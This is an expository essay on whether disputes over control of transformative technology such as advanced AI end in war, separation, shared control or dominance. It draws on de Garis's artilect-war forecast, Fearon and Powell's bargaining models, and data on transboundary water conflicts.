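# Do conflicts over who controls transformative technology end in violence or in peaceful separation?

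## The question, the possible outcomes, and how to count them

A transformative technology is one that people expect to change the distribution of wealth or power on the scale of industrialisation or nuclear weapons. People quarrel over who should control such a technology, and sometimes over whether anyone should build it. Advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most cognitive work, is the current candidate. Hugo de Garis, a researcher who worked on artificial brains, made one of the earliest forecasts of how a quarrel over advanced AI would end. He predicted a world war that would kill billions, fought between people who want to build godlike machines and people determined to stop them.

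### De Garis's artilect war

The prediction first appeared in the essay *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990). "Artilect", short for artificial intellect, is de Garis's word for a machine far beyond human intelligence. He called those who want to build artilects Cosmists, because they think on the scale of the cosmos, and those who want to prevent it Terrans, after the Latin for earth. His book draft *The Artilect War* (2001) develops the argument at length, and a short 2008 conference paper with the same title condenses it.

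De Garis's argument begins with hardware. He estimated that the human brain performs about 10^16 elementary operations a second and that a hand-held machine storing one bit on each atom could perform 10^40. He expected storage of that density by about 2020, but it did not arrive, and switching speed is not the same as intelligence. The rest of the argument depends little on these figures, because it requires only machines that people believe could surpass humans.

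In the next stage of his scenario, smart household machines become the world's largest industry, while the American and Chinese defence ministries each fear that the other will field cleverer robot soldiers, so nobody dares to stop. Owners notice their machines catching up with them in intelligence. Then something goes badly wrong (one of his examples is a household machine that poisons its owners), and unease turns into panic. Saboteurs burn robot factories and assassins kill company heads. Real attacks on AI companies have since occurred. The Terrans conclude that killing a few million Cosmists is justified if it saves billions of people, and that they must do it before artilects exist, because afterwards no human army could win. Scholars of war call this a preventive attack, one meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The Cosmists can follow the same reasoning, so they arm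 themselves and wait for the attack.

De Garis extrapolates from the death tolls of past wars to estimate that a major war in the late 21st century would kill billions of people. He puts the toll at 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second.

In 1990 de Garis suggested avoiding war by moving whole populations of Cosmist scientists to a distant planet, where they could build their machines and suffer the consequences alone. He doubted that Terran politicians would accept this, since the artilects might come back. The 2001 draft turns the idea into a story. Governments ban artilects above a fixed level of intelligence. Japan, or some other country whose income depends on the industry, may hold out for a while, but every country eventually adopts the ban. A few hundred Cosmists then pose as a mining company and set up a secret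 colony in the asteroid belt, taking with them a weapon able to devastate the Earth. When the Terrans find the colony, they threaten to destroy it, and the colonists threaten the Earth in return. The result is a balance of terror like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Terrans in the story don't feel safe however far away the colony is, because its machines could still return.

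De Garis does not explain how the standoff becomes a war. He writes only, "Imagine now that a war does break out." The standoff he takes as his model never became a direct war between the two superpowers. He admits that everything after the worldwide ban, including the war, is speculation.

The forecast rests on several other assumptions, most of which de Garis states. One is that progress is gradual. If machines surpassed human intelligence quickly, he says, the human conflict would become irrelevant. Another is that nobody can show an artilect to be safe, because engineers will have to evolve such machines by trial and error and will not understand the result. He also assumes the only choice is whether to build artilects, although his own story includes a limit on machine intelligence that still permits useful machines. Finally, the forecast requires two sides of roughly equal strength.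 He cites votes taken at his lectures as evidence of an even split, with results between 40/60 and 60/40. Yet he also expects most people to side with the Terrans when the choice becomes real. A fringe group opposed by every government would be more likely to end up in prison than to fight a war, which may be why his story requires a secret colony with a secret weapon.

De Garis also gives too little support for the step from scattered attacks to general war. *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (Fearon and Laitin 1996) examines why violence between individuals of different ethnic groups so seldom grows into violence between the groups. Its game-theoretic model describes two mechanisms. In one, individuals hold back because they fear that any quarrel will quickly spread beyond the people who started it. In the other, each group punishes its own offenders, and the other group, expecting this,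 does not retaliate. Cosmists and Terrans are not ethnic groups, but nothing in de Garis's account rules out either mechanism. A Terran movement that handed its arsonists to the police, for example, would stop the escalation. Hostile camps alone are not enough to cause a war, since they already exist. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson 2026), an article from the Marine Corps University Press, sorts the current debate into three competing "AI tribes".

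### Four ways a contest can end

Violence and peaceful separation are the two outcomes de Garis emphasizes, since his Cosmists either fight on Earth or try to leave it. His story also contains two others. The Terrans win without a war when the hold-out countries give in and accept the ban. And if every country had kept to an agreed limit on machine intelligence, rivals would have governed the technology together.

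Violence means that one party uses physical force against another, on any scale from assassination to war. In 1642 Charles I and the English Parliament each claimed the right to command the militia. Neither would yield it, and by autumn their armies were fighting.

In a separation, the parties stop sharing an institution, territory or technology, and each runs its own. Adolf and Rudolf Dassler did this in 1948, when they split their family shoe company into two businesses that became Adidas and Puma.

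Under shared control, the parties keep one common asset and govern it by agreed rules. American sewing-machine makers spent the early 1850s suing one another because each held patents that the others needed. In 1856 the leading firms pooled their patents and licensed them for a fee.

In uncontested dominance, one side takes control and the other gives way without fighting. In 1898, for example, a small French expedition occupied Fashoda, on the upper Nile in Sudan. A much larger British force arrived, the two governments came close to war, and France withdrew.

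"Uncontested" means only that there was no fighting. Threats did much to settle the Fashoda dispute, and an uncontested outcome can be thoroughly unjust. Uncontested outcomes are also easy to find. Christopher Blattman of the University of Chicago points out in the Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* that Russia subjugated Belarus without a war, and that few of its contests with its neighbours led to fighting.

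The categories overlap because wars usually end in a division, a shared arrangement or one side's rule. A partition agreed after years of killing is a separation, but it is not evidence that separation prevents violence. Classifying a case therefore depends on whether force came before the settlement.

### Parties, stakes and exits

The likely endings depend a good deal on who the parties are. Two states have no court or police force above them, so each must consider what the other could do by force. But a company's own government can fine it, ban its products or seize them, and the company's best responses are to hire lawyers and to relocate. Such disputes can also draw in other states. In the 1980s a subsidiary of the Japanese firm Toshiba sold the Soviet Union machine tools that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. *Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) lists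 the affair as a confrontation among the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan.

Founders of one company, like the Dasslers, quarrel under contract law and can usually part ways. Developers and their opponents are harder to separate, because they often live under the same government and an opponent who wants a machine never to exist gains nothing from a share of it. Finally, AI systems might themselves become parties. In his 1990 essay, De Garis treated this as a separate contest over whether human beings or artilects will be the dominant species. Fear of losing that contest sets his Terrans against the Cosmists. History has no cases in which a machine was a party. Evidence about one pairing should be applied to another with care, since an amicable split between two founders is weak evidence about how a conflict between two nuclear powers would end.

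Few real contests are strictly zero-sum, although people often describe contests over powerful technology that way. In a zero-sum contest, the two sides' results add up to the same total in every outcome, so whatever one side gains the other loses. Chess is an example, and so is a quarrel over a prize worth 100 if the only open question is how to divide it. But nearly all fighting destroys something that both sides value. Suppose the rivals for the prize can also fight, with even chances of winning, and that fighting destroys 20 of the 100. Each can then expect 40 from a fight, compared with 50 from an equal split. The contest is no longer zero-sum, because both sides would rather avoid fighting. The bargaining explanation of war starts from this observation. Blattman, in the Modern War Institute article, describes going to war as a gamble for "the shrunken and damaged remains".

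De Garis's contest is closer to zero-sum than most, because one side's success over whether artilects will exist is the other's defeat. Still, both sides live on the same planet, and both lose if billions die. De Garis assumes the leaders hardly care about this: his Cosmists would accept a billion deaths to build one artilect, and his Terrans would accept no risk at all. Such fanatics exist, but his prediction holds only if they lead both sides and stay in charge as the likely death toll becomes clear.

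An exit option is a party's ability to leave the contest and live tolerably well by its own standards. Exit ends a conflict only if those who leave can manage alone and those they leave behind stop objecting to what they do. Moving a thousand miles did not end the Mormons' conflict with other Americans. After mobs drove them out of Missouri and Illinois, they settled from 1847 in the valley of the Great Salt Lake, which then belonged to Mexico. The United States acquired the territory a year later, and in 1857 President Buchanan sent troops to install a new governor. The army and the Mormon militia never fought a pitched battle, and the two sides came to terms in 1858. De Garis's asteroid colonists might well manage alone, but the Terrans would still object because they believe the colonists would endanger Earth even from there.

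### Counting the disputes that stayed peaceful

Collecting wars and looking at what came before them doesn't show how often contests end in war. Suppose, for example, that 500 disputes took place in some period and that the rivals held hostile ideologies in 400 of them.

| Dispute | Ended in war | Ended without war | Total | Share ending in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile ideologies | 8 | 392 | 400 | 2% |
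| No hostile ideologies | 2 | 98 | 100 | 2% |
| All disputes | 10 | 490 | 500 | 2% |

In the full table, ideology made no difference to whether a dispute ended in war. A researcher who collects only wars sees only the first column, where eight wars in ten involved hostile ideologies, and could mistake ideology for a cause. The researcher also can't calculate the 2% rate of war without counting the peaceful disputes. If there had been 10 of those instead of 490, the same ten wars would mean that half of all disputes end in war.

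Blattman compares scholars who make this mistake to intensive-care doctors who have forgotten that most people are healthy. He notes that accounts of the First World War dwell on blundering, nationalist leaders, yet much the same leaders had come through Fashoda, Austria's seizure of Bosnia in 1908 and two Balkan wars without a general European war. His remark in the Modern War Institute article that a thousand wars have been averted for every one fought is a figure of speech, and nobody has made that count. Fearon and Laitin report the same distortion in writing on ethnic conflict, where journalists and scholars give the impression that violence between groups is normal, when peace is far more common. De Garis's curve of war deaths may give some indication of how deadly another great war would be, but it can't be used to estimate how likely one is, because all three of its points are wars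 that happened.

Researchers have tried to count the disputes that stayed peaceful, with partial success. Correlates of War's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, a standard dataset, covers 1816 to 2014 and includes confrontations that never became wars. But it includes a dispute only if a state threatened, displayed or used military force, so it omits quarrels that governments settled by diplomacy alone. The International Crisis Behavior Project counts 476 international crises between the end of 1918 and 2015, but only those in which leaders saw a heightened chance of military hostilities. Iakhnis and James looked for milder cases, or "near crises", in which a government perceived a threat to its basic values and limited time to respond but no heightened chance of fighting. Assistants searched news archives month by month, and the team kept roughly one candidate in six. They found 86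 near crises that never grew into crises.

There are fewer than a fifth as many near crises as crises, which is surprising because mild confrontations should outnumber severe ones. Iakhnis and James take the scarcity as a sign that their definition isolates cases that could have gone either way. It may also reflect how little newspapers report about quarrels that fade. Iakhnis and James's statistical comparison finds that the factors separating near crises from crises differ somewhat from those separating crises from wars, so a study that starts at the crisis stage can misjudge both what starts conflicts and how often they occur.

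A longer list of cases would not settle the matter, because the share of disputes that end in war depends on what counts as a dispute. That share is almost zero if every diplomatic complaint is included, and higher if only armed standoffs are. A rate of violence therefore means little without the rule used to select the cases. Some of the four outcomes are also more likely to go unrecorded than others. Wars leave archives and graves, and separations leave borders or rival firms, but a government or company that sees it will lose and gives way before anyone has made a public threat may leave no evidence for researchers to find. Most datasets therefore probably undercount uncontested dominance more than any other outcome.

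## Bargaining theory: when rivals divide a prize and when they fight

A complete count of disputes would not explain why some end in war. Because fighting destroys lives and wealth, both sides would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the terms that a war is likely to produce. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treated the failure to find such terms as the central puzzle about war and used a small model to show what an explanation must account for.

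### The range of deals that beat war

Two sides, A and B, want shares of a prize worth 1. A division x gives A the share x and leaves B with 1 − x. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, and A wins with probability p. War also inflicts a loss of a on A and b on B, whoever wins. So A can expect p − a from a war, and B can expect 1 − p − b. A prefers any x above p − a to war. B prefers any x below p + b, because that leaves it more than 1 − p − b. Both sides therefore prefer any division between p − a and p + b to war, and these divisions make up the bargaining range.

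Suppose that A's chance of winning, p, is 0.6 and that war would cost each side 0.1. A can expect 0.5 from fighting and B can expect 0.3, for a total of 0.8 from a prize worth 1. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than war would. The width of this range, 0.2, is the sum of the two costs, so the range exists as long as fighting costs anything. A change in relative strength moves the range without closing it. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, the range would run from 0.8 to 1. B would expect nothing from a war and would give up most of the prize without fighting, which is how uncontested dominance appears in the model.

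The costs a and b measure the harm each side expects from war relative to how much it values the prize, so a side that cares enormously about winning has a low cost even if it expects terrible losses. De Garis's fanatical Cosmists have a cost close to zero. If their enemies care as much about winning, the bargaining range becomes very narrow.

Fearon's argument needs three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that each side would win, even if neither side knows it. Second, neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, so each likes a sure half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception. Third, the parties can divide the prize finely enough to reach a split within the bargaining range.

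Given these assumptions, many familiar explanations of war are incomplete, including hostility between the two sides, the absence of a world government, and one side's expectation of gaining more from war than it has now. If A currently holds 0.4 of the prize and expects 0.5 from war, it prefers war to the status quo, but B would rather give A 0.55 than fight. For war to occur, something must prevent B from making that offer or A from trusting it.

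### Bluffing

The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In the example, the true chances of winning are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If A believes its chance is 0.8 and B believes its own is 0.5, A will refuse anything below 0.7 and B will refuse anything below 0.4, so no division satisfies both. A deal remains possible as long as the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1 by no more than the combined costs of war, which are 0.2 here.

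Fearon argues that rational people with the same information should reach the same conclusion, so rational leaders' estimates can differ only if each side knows something the other doesn't, such as the quality of its troops or its public's tolerance for a long war. Both sides then have a reason to share what they know, because doing so would reveal a deal that both prefer to fighting. The obstacle is that each side also wants the best deal within the range, and it can often get a better one by seeming stronger or more determined than it is.

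War can follow even when the two sides agree about the odds. Suppose p is still 0.6, but A can't tell whether war would cost B 0.05 or 0.25 and thinks the two equally likely. A could demand 0.65, which B would accept in either case, or 0.85. If A demands 0.85 and B's cost is high, B accepts, since war would bring it only 0.15. If B's cost is low, B fights, and A can expect 0.5. On average the larger demand brings A 0.675, slightly more than the smaller one, so A makes it and runs an even chance of war. A can't solve this by asking B about its costs. If claiming a low cost would win B a better offer, B will claim one whatever the truth, and A will learn nothing.

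Rivals therefore try to show their resolve by mobilising troops, signing alliances, or making public threats that a leader can't withdraw without disgrace at home. These signals can be convincing because they raise the danger of war, and a less determined government would be unwilling to take that risk.

In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but the warning made little impression in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor hid how firmly he was backing Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. Fearon suggests that this may be why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had become harder for everyone.

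The 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows the same difficulty with military strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces and knew far more about its own recently reformed army. But it could not use this knowledge to frighten Russia into a deal, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast and explaining the war plan would have ruined it. Governments with secret weapons programmes face the same choice, since proof of what a new weapon can do may help a rival copy or counter it.

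In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell thought that theorists had relied too heavily on mutual ignorance to explain war. Each side learns about the other by fighting, so a war that begins in mutual ignorance ought to end fairly soon. Wars between states mostly do, and the 78 fought between 1816 and 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average. But of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten, by which time the fighters knew each other's strength and resolve fairly well.

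Powell also finds that bluffing is an odd explanation for the war in 1939. Britain made concessions during the years when it was unsure what would satisfy Hitler, and went to war after becoming fairly confident that nothing it was willing to give would be enough. Fearon himself noted that if hidden military strength often mattered, leaders should become less confident of winning when an adversary refuses to back down, but he knew of no clear case in which they had.

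### Promises that nobody can enforce

In a commitment problem, both sides can see a deal they would prefer to war, but they know that one of them will have reason to break it. Citizens can often solve this problem with a contract that a court will enforce, but states can't. Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each prefers peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can safely turn around. The hope of future cooperation doesn't restrain them, because the one who is shot can't retaliate.

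The danger in this story comes from the advantage of striking first. Suppose that A, in the earlier example, would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did. To refrain from attacking, A must have at least 0.65 of the prize and B must have at least 0.45. Those shares add up to 1.1, more than the whole prize, so no division can satisfy both. In general, no stable division exists once the difference between A's two chances of winning (here 0.3) exceeds the combined costs of war (here 0.2).

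A war that starts for this reason is pre-emptive, meaning that one side attacks to forestall an assault it thinks is imminent. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused a war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in that advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks the advantage more often narrows the bargaining range, which leaves less room for error when the parties are also bluffing.

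### A rival that is growing stronger

The preventive attack that de Garis's Terrans plan also arises from a commitment problem, because nothing would hold the Cosmists to their earlier promises once they had their artilects. Powell traces preventive and pre-emptive wars to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. For example, a side that forgoes the first strike becomes weaker because its opponent can then strike first.

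A model with two periods shows how large the shift must be. In each period the two sides divide a prize worth 1. A gain in the second period is worth d times as much as the same gain in the first, where the discount factor d lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient parties. The rising side would win a war with probability p in the first period and a higher probability q in the second. War costs the declining side c. Whoever wins a war in the first period keeps the whole prize in both periods. As in Fearon's version, the rising side makes the demands.

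It is easiest to start with the second period. If the declining side fought then, it could expect 1 − q − c, so the rising side will leave it exactly that much and no more. In the first period the rising side can try to buy peace, but it can't hand over more than the whole of that period's prize. The best peaceful result for the declining side is therefore

1 + d(1 − q − c).

If the declining side fights immediately, it wins with probability 1 − p, holds the prize for both periods, and pays the cost of war once. It can expect

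(1 − p)(1 + d) − c.

It fights when this is larger than the best peaceful result. After cancelling the terms common to both expressions, the condition is

d(q − p) > p + c(1 − d).

The left-hand side is the growth in the rival's chance of winning, discounted because it lies in the future. On the right, p is what the declining side gains today by accepting the whole prize instead of fighting for an expected share of 1 − p. The last term is the small saving from bearing the cost of war later. The declining side bears this cost even if no war occurs in the second period, because the rising side exploits its opponent's wish to avoid the cost by offering that much less.

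Let d = 0.9, p = 0.3 and c = 0.05, and compare a rival whose chance of winning will rise to 0.9 with one whose chance will rise only to 0.6.

| Rival's later chance, q | d(q − p) | p + c(1 − d) | Value of fighting now | Best peaceful result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.305 | 1.28 | 1.045 | War |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.305 | 1.28 | 1.315 | Peace |

The dividing line is at a q of about 0.64. Just below it, at a q of 0.6, the rising side has to give up at least 96.5 per cent of the first period's prize to avoid an attack, and it recovers its position only in the second period.

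When q is 0.9, both sides can still see that splitting the prize 70 to 30 in both periods would be better than war, because that split matches the present odds and avoids the losses from fighting. But the declining side knows that the rising side will be able to demand 95 per cent in the second period.

In this model, the declining side fights because it fears the terms of a later peace, not because it expects an attack. If it let the first period pass without fighting, the second would be peaceful too. Fearon interprets the 1991 war over Kuwait this way. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great influence over the price of oil. The argument does not require either side to misjudge the other's intentions.

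Much depends on the assumption that the winner keeps the prize in both periods. Suppose instead that a war settles only the first period, and that the rival's chance of winning rises to q regardless. The declining side then expects 1 − p − c in the first period if it fights, but could have the whole prize if it keeps the peace. Its prospects in the second period are the same either way, so it never attacks. A preventive war makes sense only if victory stops the rival's rise or secures something that will outlast it. Bombing a laboratory may do neither if the scientists survive and the knowledge has already spread.

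In Powell's model, the declining side makes the offers, which gives it better terms later and makes it slower to fight. If war also takes 0.05 from the rising side, the dividing line moves up to a q of about 0.74, and the outcomes of both examples stay the same. A longer future makes the declining side quicker to fight. Powell shows that if very patient parties divide a prize endlessly, war follows when it would destroy a tenth of the prize's value and the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase by just over 11 percentage points. Without war, the declining side would have to accept the worse terms for ever.

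His general condition for bargaining to fail is that what one side could secure by force grows, in a single period, by more than the whole surplus that peace preserves. No credible offer can then prevent a fight. The speed of the rise therefore matters as well as its size. A rise that would cause a war if it took one year need not cause one over thirty, because the rising side can compensate its rival for each small step as it comes.

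Preventive motives seem common in history. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army, and Russia could not commit itself to restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. But German leaders also seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would give way. Fearon concludes that their fear probably did not cause the war alone, but made them much more willing to risk one.

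A rising state can sometimes avoid the problem by limiting its own rise. Under the old European practice of compensation, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, and sometimes did. This works only if the state can transfer or give up a source of its strength, and its rivals can see it do so. Experimenters have tested the effect of power shifts in the laboratory, and analysts apply the same logic to a possible war over advanced AI.

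Shifts of power inside a country can have a similar effect. Powell describes a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in office if it fights and wins than if it settles. The country as a whole would gain from a settlement, and the opposition could in principle compensate the rulers for accepting one. But the opposition can't commit to compensating them once it is in power, so the rulers may choose war.

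### Prizes that make their holder stronger

Sometimes the prize itself shifts the balance of power. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory, where land gained today improves a state's chance of winning a later war. If that chance falls smoothly as a state gives up land, the state under pressure in the model makes one concession after another instead of fighting, because each loss is too small to be worth a war.

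In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, and each slice is c(1 − d)², where c is the defender's cost of war. If c is half of what all the land yields in one period, and d is 0.9, each slice is half of one per cent of the land. A defender that starts with half the land loses the last of it after a hundred periods. If land had no effect on military power, the other side could take 5 per cent immediately but would then have to stop. A defender therefore loses ground more slowly when the prize is a source of power, but may eventually lose everything.

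How far the slide goes depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning. If a little more land brings a lot more strength (offence dominance), a state that starts well behind loses everything or nearly everything. Under defence dominance, extra land adds less strength, so the state giving ground reaches a point where it would rather fight than yield more, and the two settle into a rough balance.

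Gradual concessions give way to war when a small concession would cause a jump in the opponent's strength. Fearon imagines two capitals with a river between them. A state that holds its own bank can defend itself easily, but one that loses the bank is open to rapid conquest. If its opponent isn't content with the river as a border, the defender may fight at once, because even a small foothold on its bank would give the opponent too great an advantage. In his 1995 article, Fearon offers the Winter War as a possible example. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns did not trust him to stop there. The Soviet Union then invaded.

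How big the jump must be to cause war depends partly on who makes the offers. Powell finds that if the dissatisfied side makes them, a jump of any size can cause war between sufficiently patient states. If the side that must concede makes them, and war would destroy a tenth of the prize, the jump has to exceed about 11 percentage points.

Control of a powerful technology may be a prize of this kind, since the technology can earn money for further research and be used to make weapons. Some technologies also speed up their own development: machine tools make better machine tools, and AI systems can help to design their successors. A party that gets a larger share today may therefore bargain from a stronger position tomorrow. In the model, whether this leads to war or to a long series of concessions depends on how suddenly the party gains strength. Selling a rival a few more computer chips would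 be like ceding a thin slice of territory, but giving it a copy of a system that can do most of its researchers' work would strengthen it more abruptly, more like letting its army across the river.

### Prizes that seem impossible to split

An indivisible prize, such as a throne, loses most of its value when split. If A and B quarrel over one, with the chances and costs of the first example, war would bring A an expected 0.5 and B an expected 0.3. Giving the prize to either leaves the other with nothing, so the one left out would rather fight. Indivisibility thus seems to explain war without any bluffing or broken promises.

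Fearon accepts the logic but doubts it describes many real disputes. The side that takes the prize can pay the other for it. In the example, A could keep the whole prize and pay B something between 0.3 and 0.5. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to allocate construction contracts.

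Rivals can also take turns holding the prize. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over who should be king of Spain, and nobody seems to have suggested that the candidates reign in alternate years. Fearon points out that the idea sounds absurd because of convention and domestic politics. In his view, such obstacles usually explain why leaders fail to create a compromise.

Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is never a separate cause of war, because the underlying obstacle is a commitment problem. A war over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, and fighting it leaves both sides worse off than drawing lots with the same odds. If they drew lots, A could expect 0.6 instead of 0.5 and B could expect 0.4 instead of 0.3, so both would prefer the draw to war. But the loser of the draw would have nothing, a war would still offer it something, and no one could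 make it accept the result. Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which saves the parties the expense of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway.

His argument also suggests when the substitutes for splitting might work. A lottery is self-enforcing if the loser's cost of war is greater than what it could hope to win by fighting. If B's cost were 0.5 instead of 0.1, B would accept a bad draw, because it could hope to win only 0.4. Payment in instalments gives both sides some protection, since A can stop paying if B attacks and B can attack if A stops paying. Taking turns is riskier when the prize strengthens its holder, because after three years of sole control over a powerful technology, a party may be too strong for anyone to make it hand over control.

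Other scholars give indivisibility more weight. In *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War* (2001), Monica Toft argues that talks between a state and an ethnic minority fail when the minority demands sovereignty over the land it occupies and the state regards that land as indivisible. In her theory, war is less likely if only one of these conditions holds and very unlikely if neither does.

She later used Russia's two wars in Chechnya, which began in 1994 and 1999, to argue that theorists had neglected indivisible issues and long time horizons. Chechen leaders wanted independence, and Moscow would not let a region leave, partly because others might follow. Long time horizons matter because the losses from a war now can look small to a nationalist thinking of future generations or a religious believer thinking of eternity.

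Bargaining theory can explain much of this without treating the land as indivisible. Moscow's worry about other regions is a concern for its reputation. Fearon himself mentions the Chechens as a small people who might fight a losing war to become known as hard to subjugate. The models can also account for long time horizons. Fearon's 1996 paper shows that when territory comes only in pieces of a fixed size, sufficiently patient states refuse to appease a dissatisfied rival with even the smallest piece, and war follows.

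But one part of the objection survives. Even though a lottery and a war may offer the same odds, a government that lost a province by drawing lots would look like a traitor to many of its citizens, while one that lost it in battle would only look beaten. The model includes what each party ends up with and the losses from fighting, but not whether people regard the method as legitimate, so Powell's proof that both sides should prefer the lottery does not answer this part of the objection.

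The political scientists Stacie Goddard and Ron Hassner ask how a prize comes to seem indivisible. In Powell's account of their work, Goddard attributes this to how the parties justify their claims while they bargain. For example, a leader who has called a city the nation's eternal capital can't easily accept half of it. Hassner believes that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and that other disputed land comes to look that way as the dispute drags on. If they are right, rivals should try to divide a prize early, before it comes to seem indivisible.

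### When an armed peace costs too much

The calculations so far leave out the cost of keeping the peace, but rivals who distrust each other spend heavily on deterrence and may have to do so indefinitely. Branislav Slantchev, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, examined how the cost of an armed peace can make war attractive. Powell notes that most formal models of war omit the cost of arms and cites Slantchev's work as an exception.

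Powell's own version compares the expense of deterrence with that of war. Suppose two states spend 12 per cent of their combined income each year on deterring each other. A war would permanently destroy 10 per cent of that income, but the winner would have nobody left to deter. War then leaves more to consume than peace does, so at least one of the states prefers to attack. This can happen even when neither side is bluffing or growing stronger.

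In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower wrote that the United States could deter the Soviet Union by staying ready to inflict the greater loss. But he feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely would drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether they owed it to future generations to start a war at the best moment. The United States never started such a war, and it kept paying to stay ready until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

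Both sides would save more by disarming together than by fighting, but each would have to trust the other not to rearm in secret, so this too is a commitment problem. A technology race could create the same pressure to fight if keeping level took a growing share of each side's income. But war is a remedy only if it ends the expense. A victor that must occupy the loser's territory or prepare for the next rival saves much less than in the example. A nuclear war would destroy far more than a tenth of the two sides' income.

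### When separation should bring peace

Bargaining theory gives reason to expect peace after rivals separate if separating removes the prize they were sharing or the shift in power that one of them feared.

Separation settles a dispute most completely when each side can leave with a full version of the prize. Programmers who disagree about the direction of an open-source program can each copy the code, and then neither group needs anything the other has. Dividing a mine or a stretch of coast is less final because each side may still want the other's part, and the border will hold only while it stays within the bargaining range.

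If separation removes the power shift, q equals p in the two-period model. The left-hand side of the condition for war is then zero, and the declining side has no reason to attack. A separation can come close to this if both sides leave with the means to defend themselves and neither takes a source of rapid growth. But if the departed rival's chance of winning will still rise from 0.3 to 0.9, the declining side has as much reason to attack as before. De Garis's Terrans are in this position when they discover the colony in the asteroid belt.

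Separation can also shift power. If the departing side takes the mountain passes, or the only laboratory able to make some vital component, the side that stays behind will be weaker in later disputes and may prefer to fight before the departure. Separation is easier when defence has the advantage over attack, because a small party can then hold what it leaves with. Fearon inferred that if nuclear weapons favour the defender, as many scholars believe, they should encourage existing states and federations to break up rather than merge.

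Even after a successful separation, former partners can no longer see what the other is doing, as they could inside a shared institution. They have to guess, which leaves more room for bluffing. If they respond by arming against each other, they may end up with the expensive kind of peace that worried Eisenhower. Inspections that both sides trust would reduce both dangers, but they may be hard to arrange after a bitter parting.

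## The record of contests over land, water and oil

Bargaining theory suggests that rivals should usually divide a prize rather than fight over it, because fighting destroys part of what both want. States have long quarrelled over land, water and oil, and researchers have counted these disputes, so the theory can be checked against many cases.

### Rivers that cross borders

In 1995 Ismail Serageldin, then a vice-president of the World Bank, predicted that the wars of the next century would be about fresh water. Aaron Wolf, a geographer at Oregon State University, and his colleagues checked the record by collecting reported incidents, friendly or hostile, between states that share a river basin. *Conflict and Cooperation over International Freshwater Resources*, by Yoffe, Wolf and Giordano, grades 1,831 such events from 1948 to 1999 on a scale from −7, a formal declaration of war over water,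 to +7, the voluntary union of two countries over water.

| Kind of event | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, including 157 treaties | 1,228 | 67% |
| Neutral | 96 | 5% |
| Hostile words | 414 | 23% |
| Diplomatic, economic or political-military hostility | 56 | 3% |
| Small-scale military acts | 16 | 0.9% |
| Extensive acts of war | 21 | 1.1% |
| Declared war over water | 0 | 0% |

Armed force was used in 37 events, or 2 per cent, and Wolf has pointed out that 30 of those were between Israel and one of its neighbours. The group's later review, *Reflections on transboundary water conflict and cooperation trends* (Turgul, McCracken and colleagues, 2024), still finds no modern war between states over water, but it reports slightly more conflict since 2000 and a slower rate of new treaties.

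These percentages describe events, and one dispute can produce a dozen rounds of talks and a single skirmish, so they don't measure the share of water disputes that turn violent. The grades also depend on who does the fighting. In June 1999 a quarrel over a watering hole near the border between Mali and Mauritania killed 13 people, but the event scores −3, the grade for diplomatic and economic hostility, presumably because the killers were herdsmen and not soldiers. Yoffe and colleagues left out border disputes, fights within a single country and attacks on dams in wars about something else. But they also missed secret cooperation, such as the "picnic table talks" between Israel and Jordan, because they worked from public reports. Their sample also leans towards the Middle East and North Africa, the least cooperative region.

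A treaty gets a high grade no matter how one-sided its terms are. Turgul and colleagues discuss the criticism that strong states, such as Israel on the Jordan and India on the Ganges, can obtain arrangements that look cooperative on paper but mostly benefit the strong state. Some of the 67 per cent is probably closer to uncontested dominance than to shared control.

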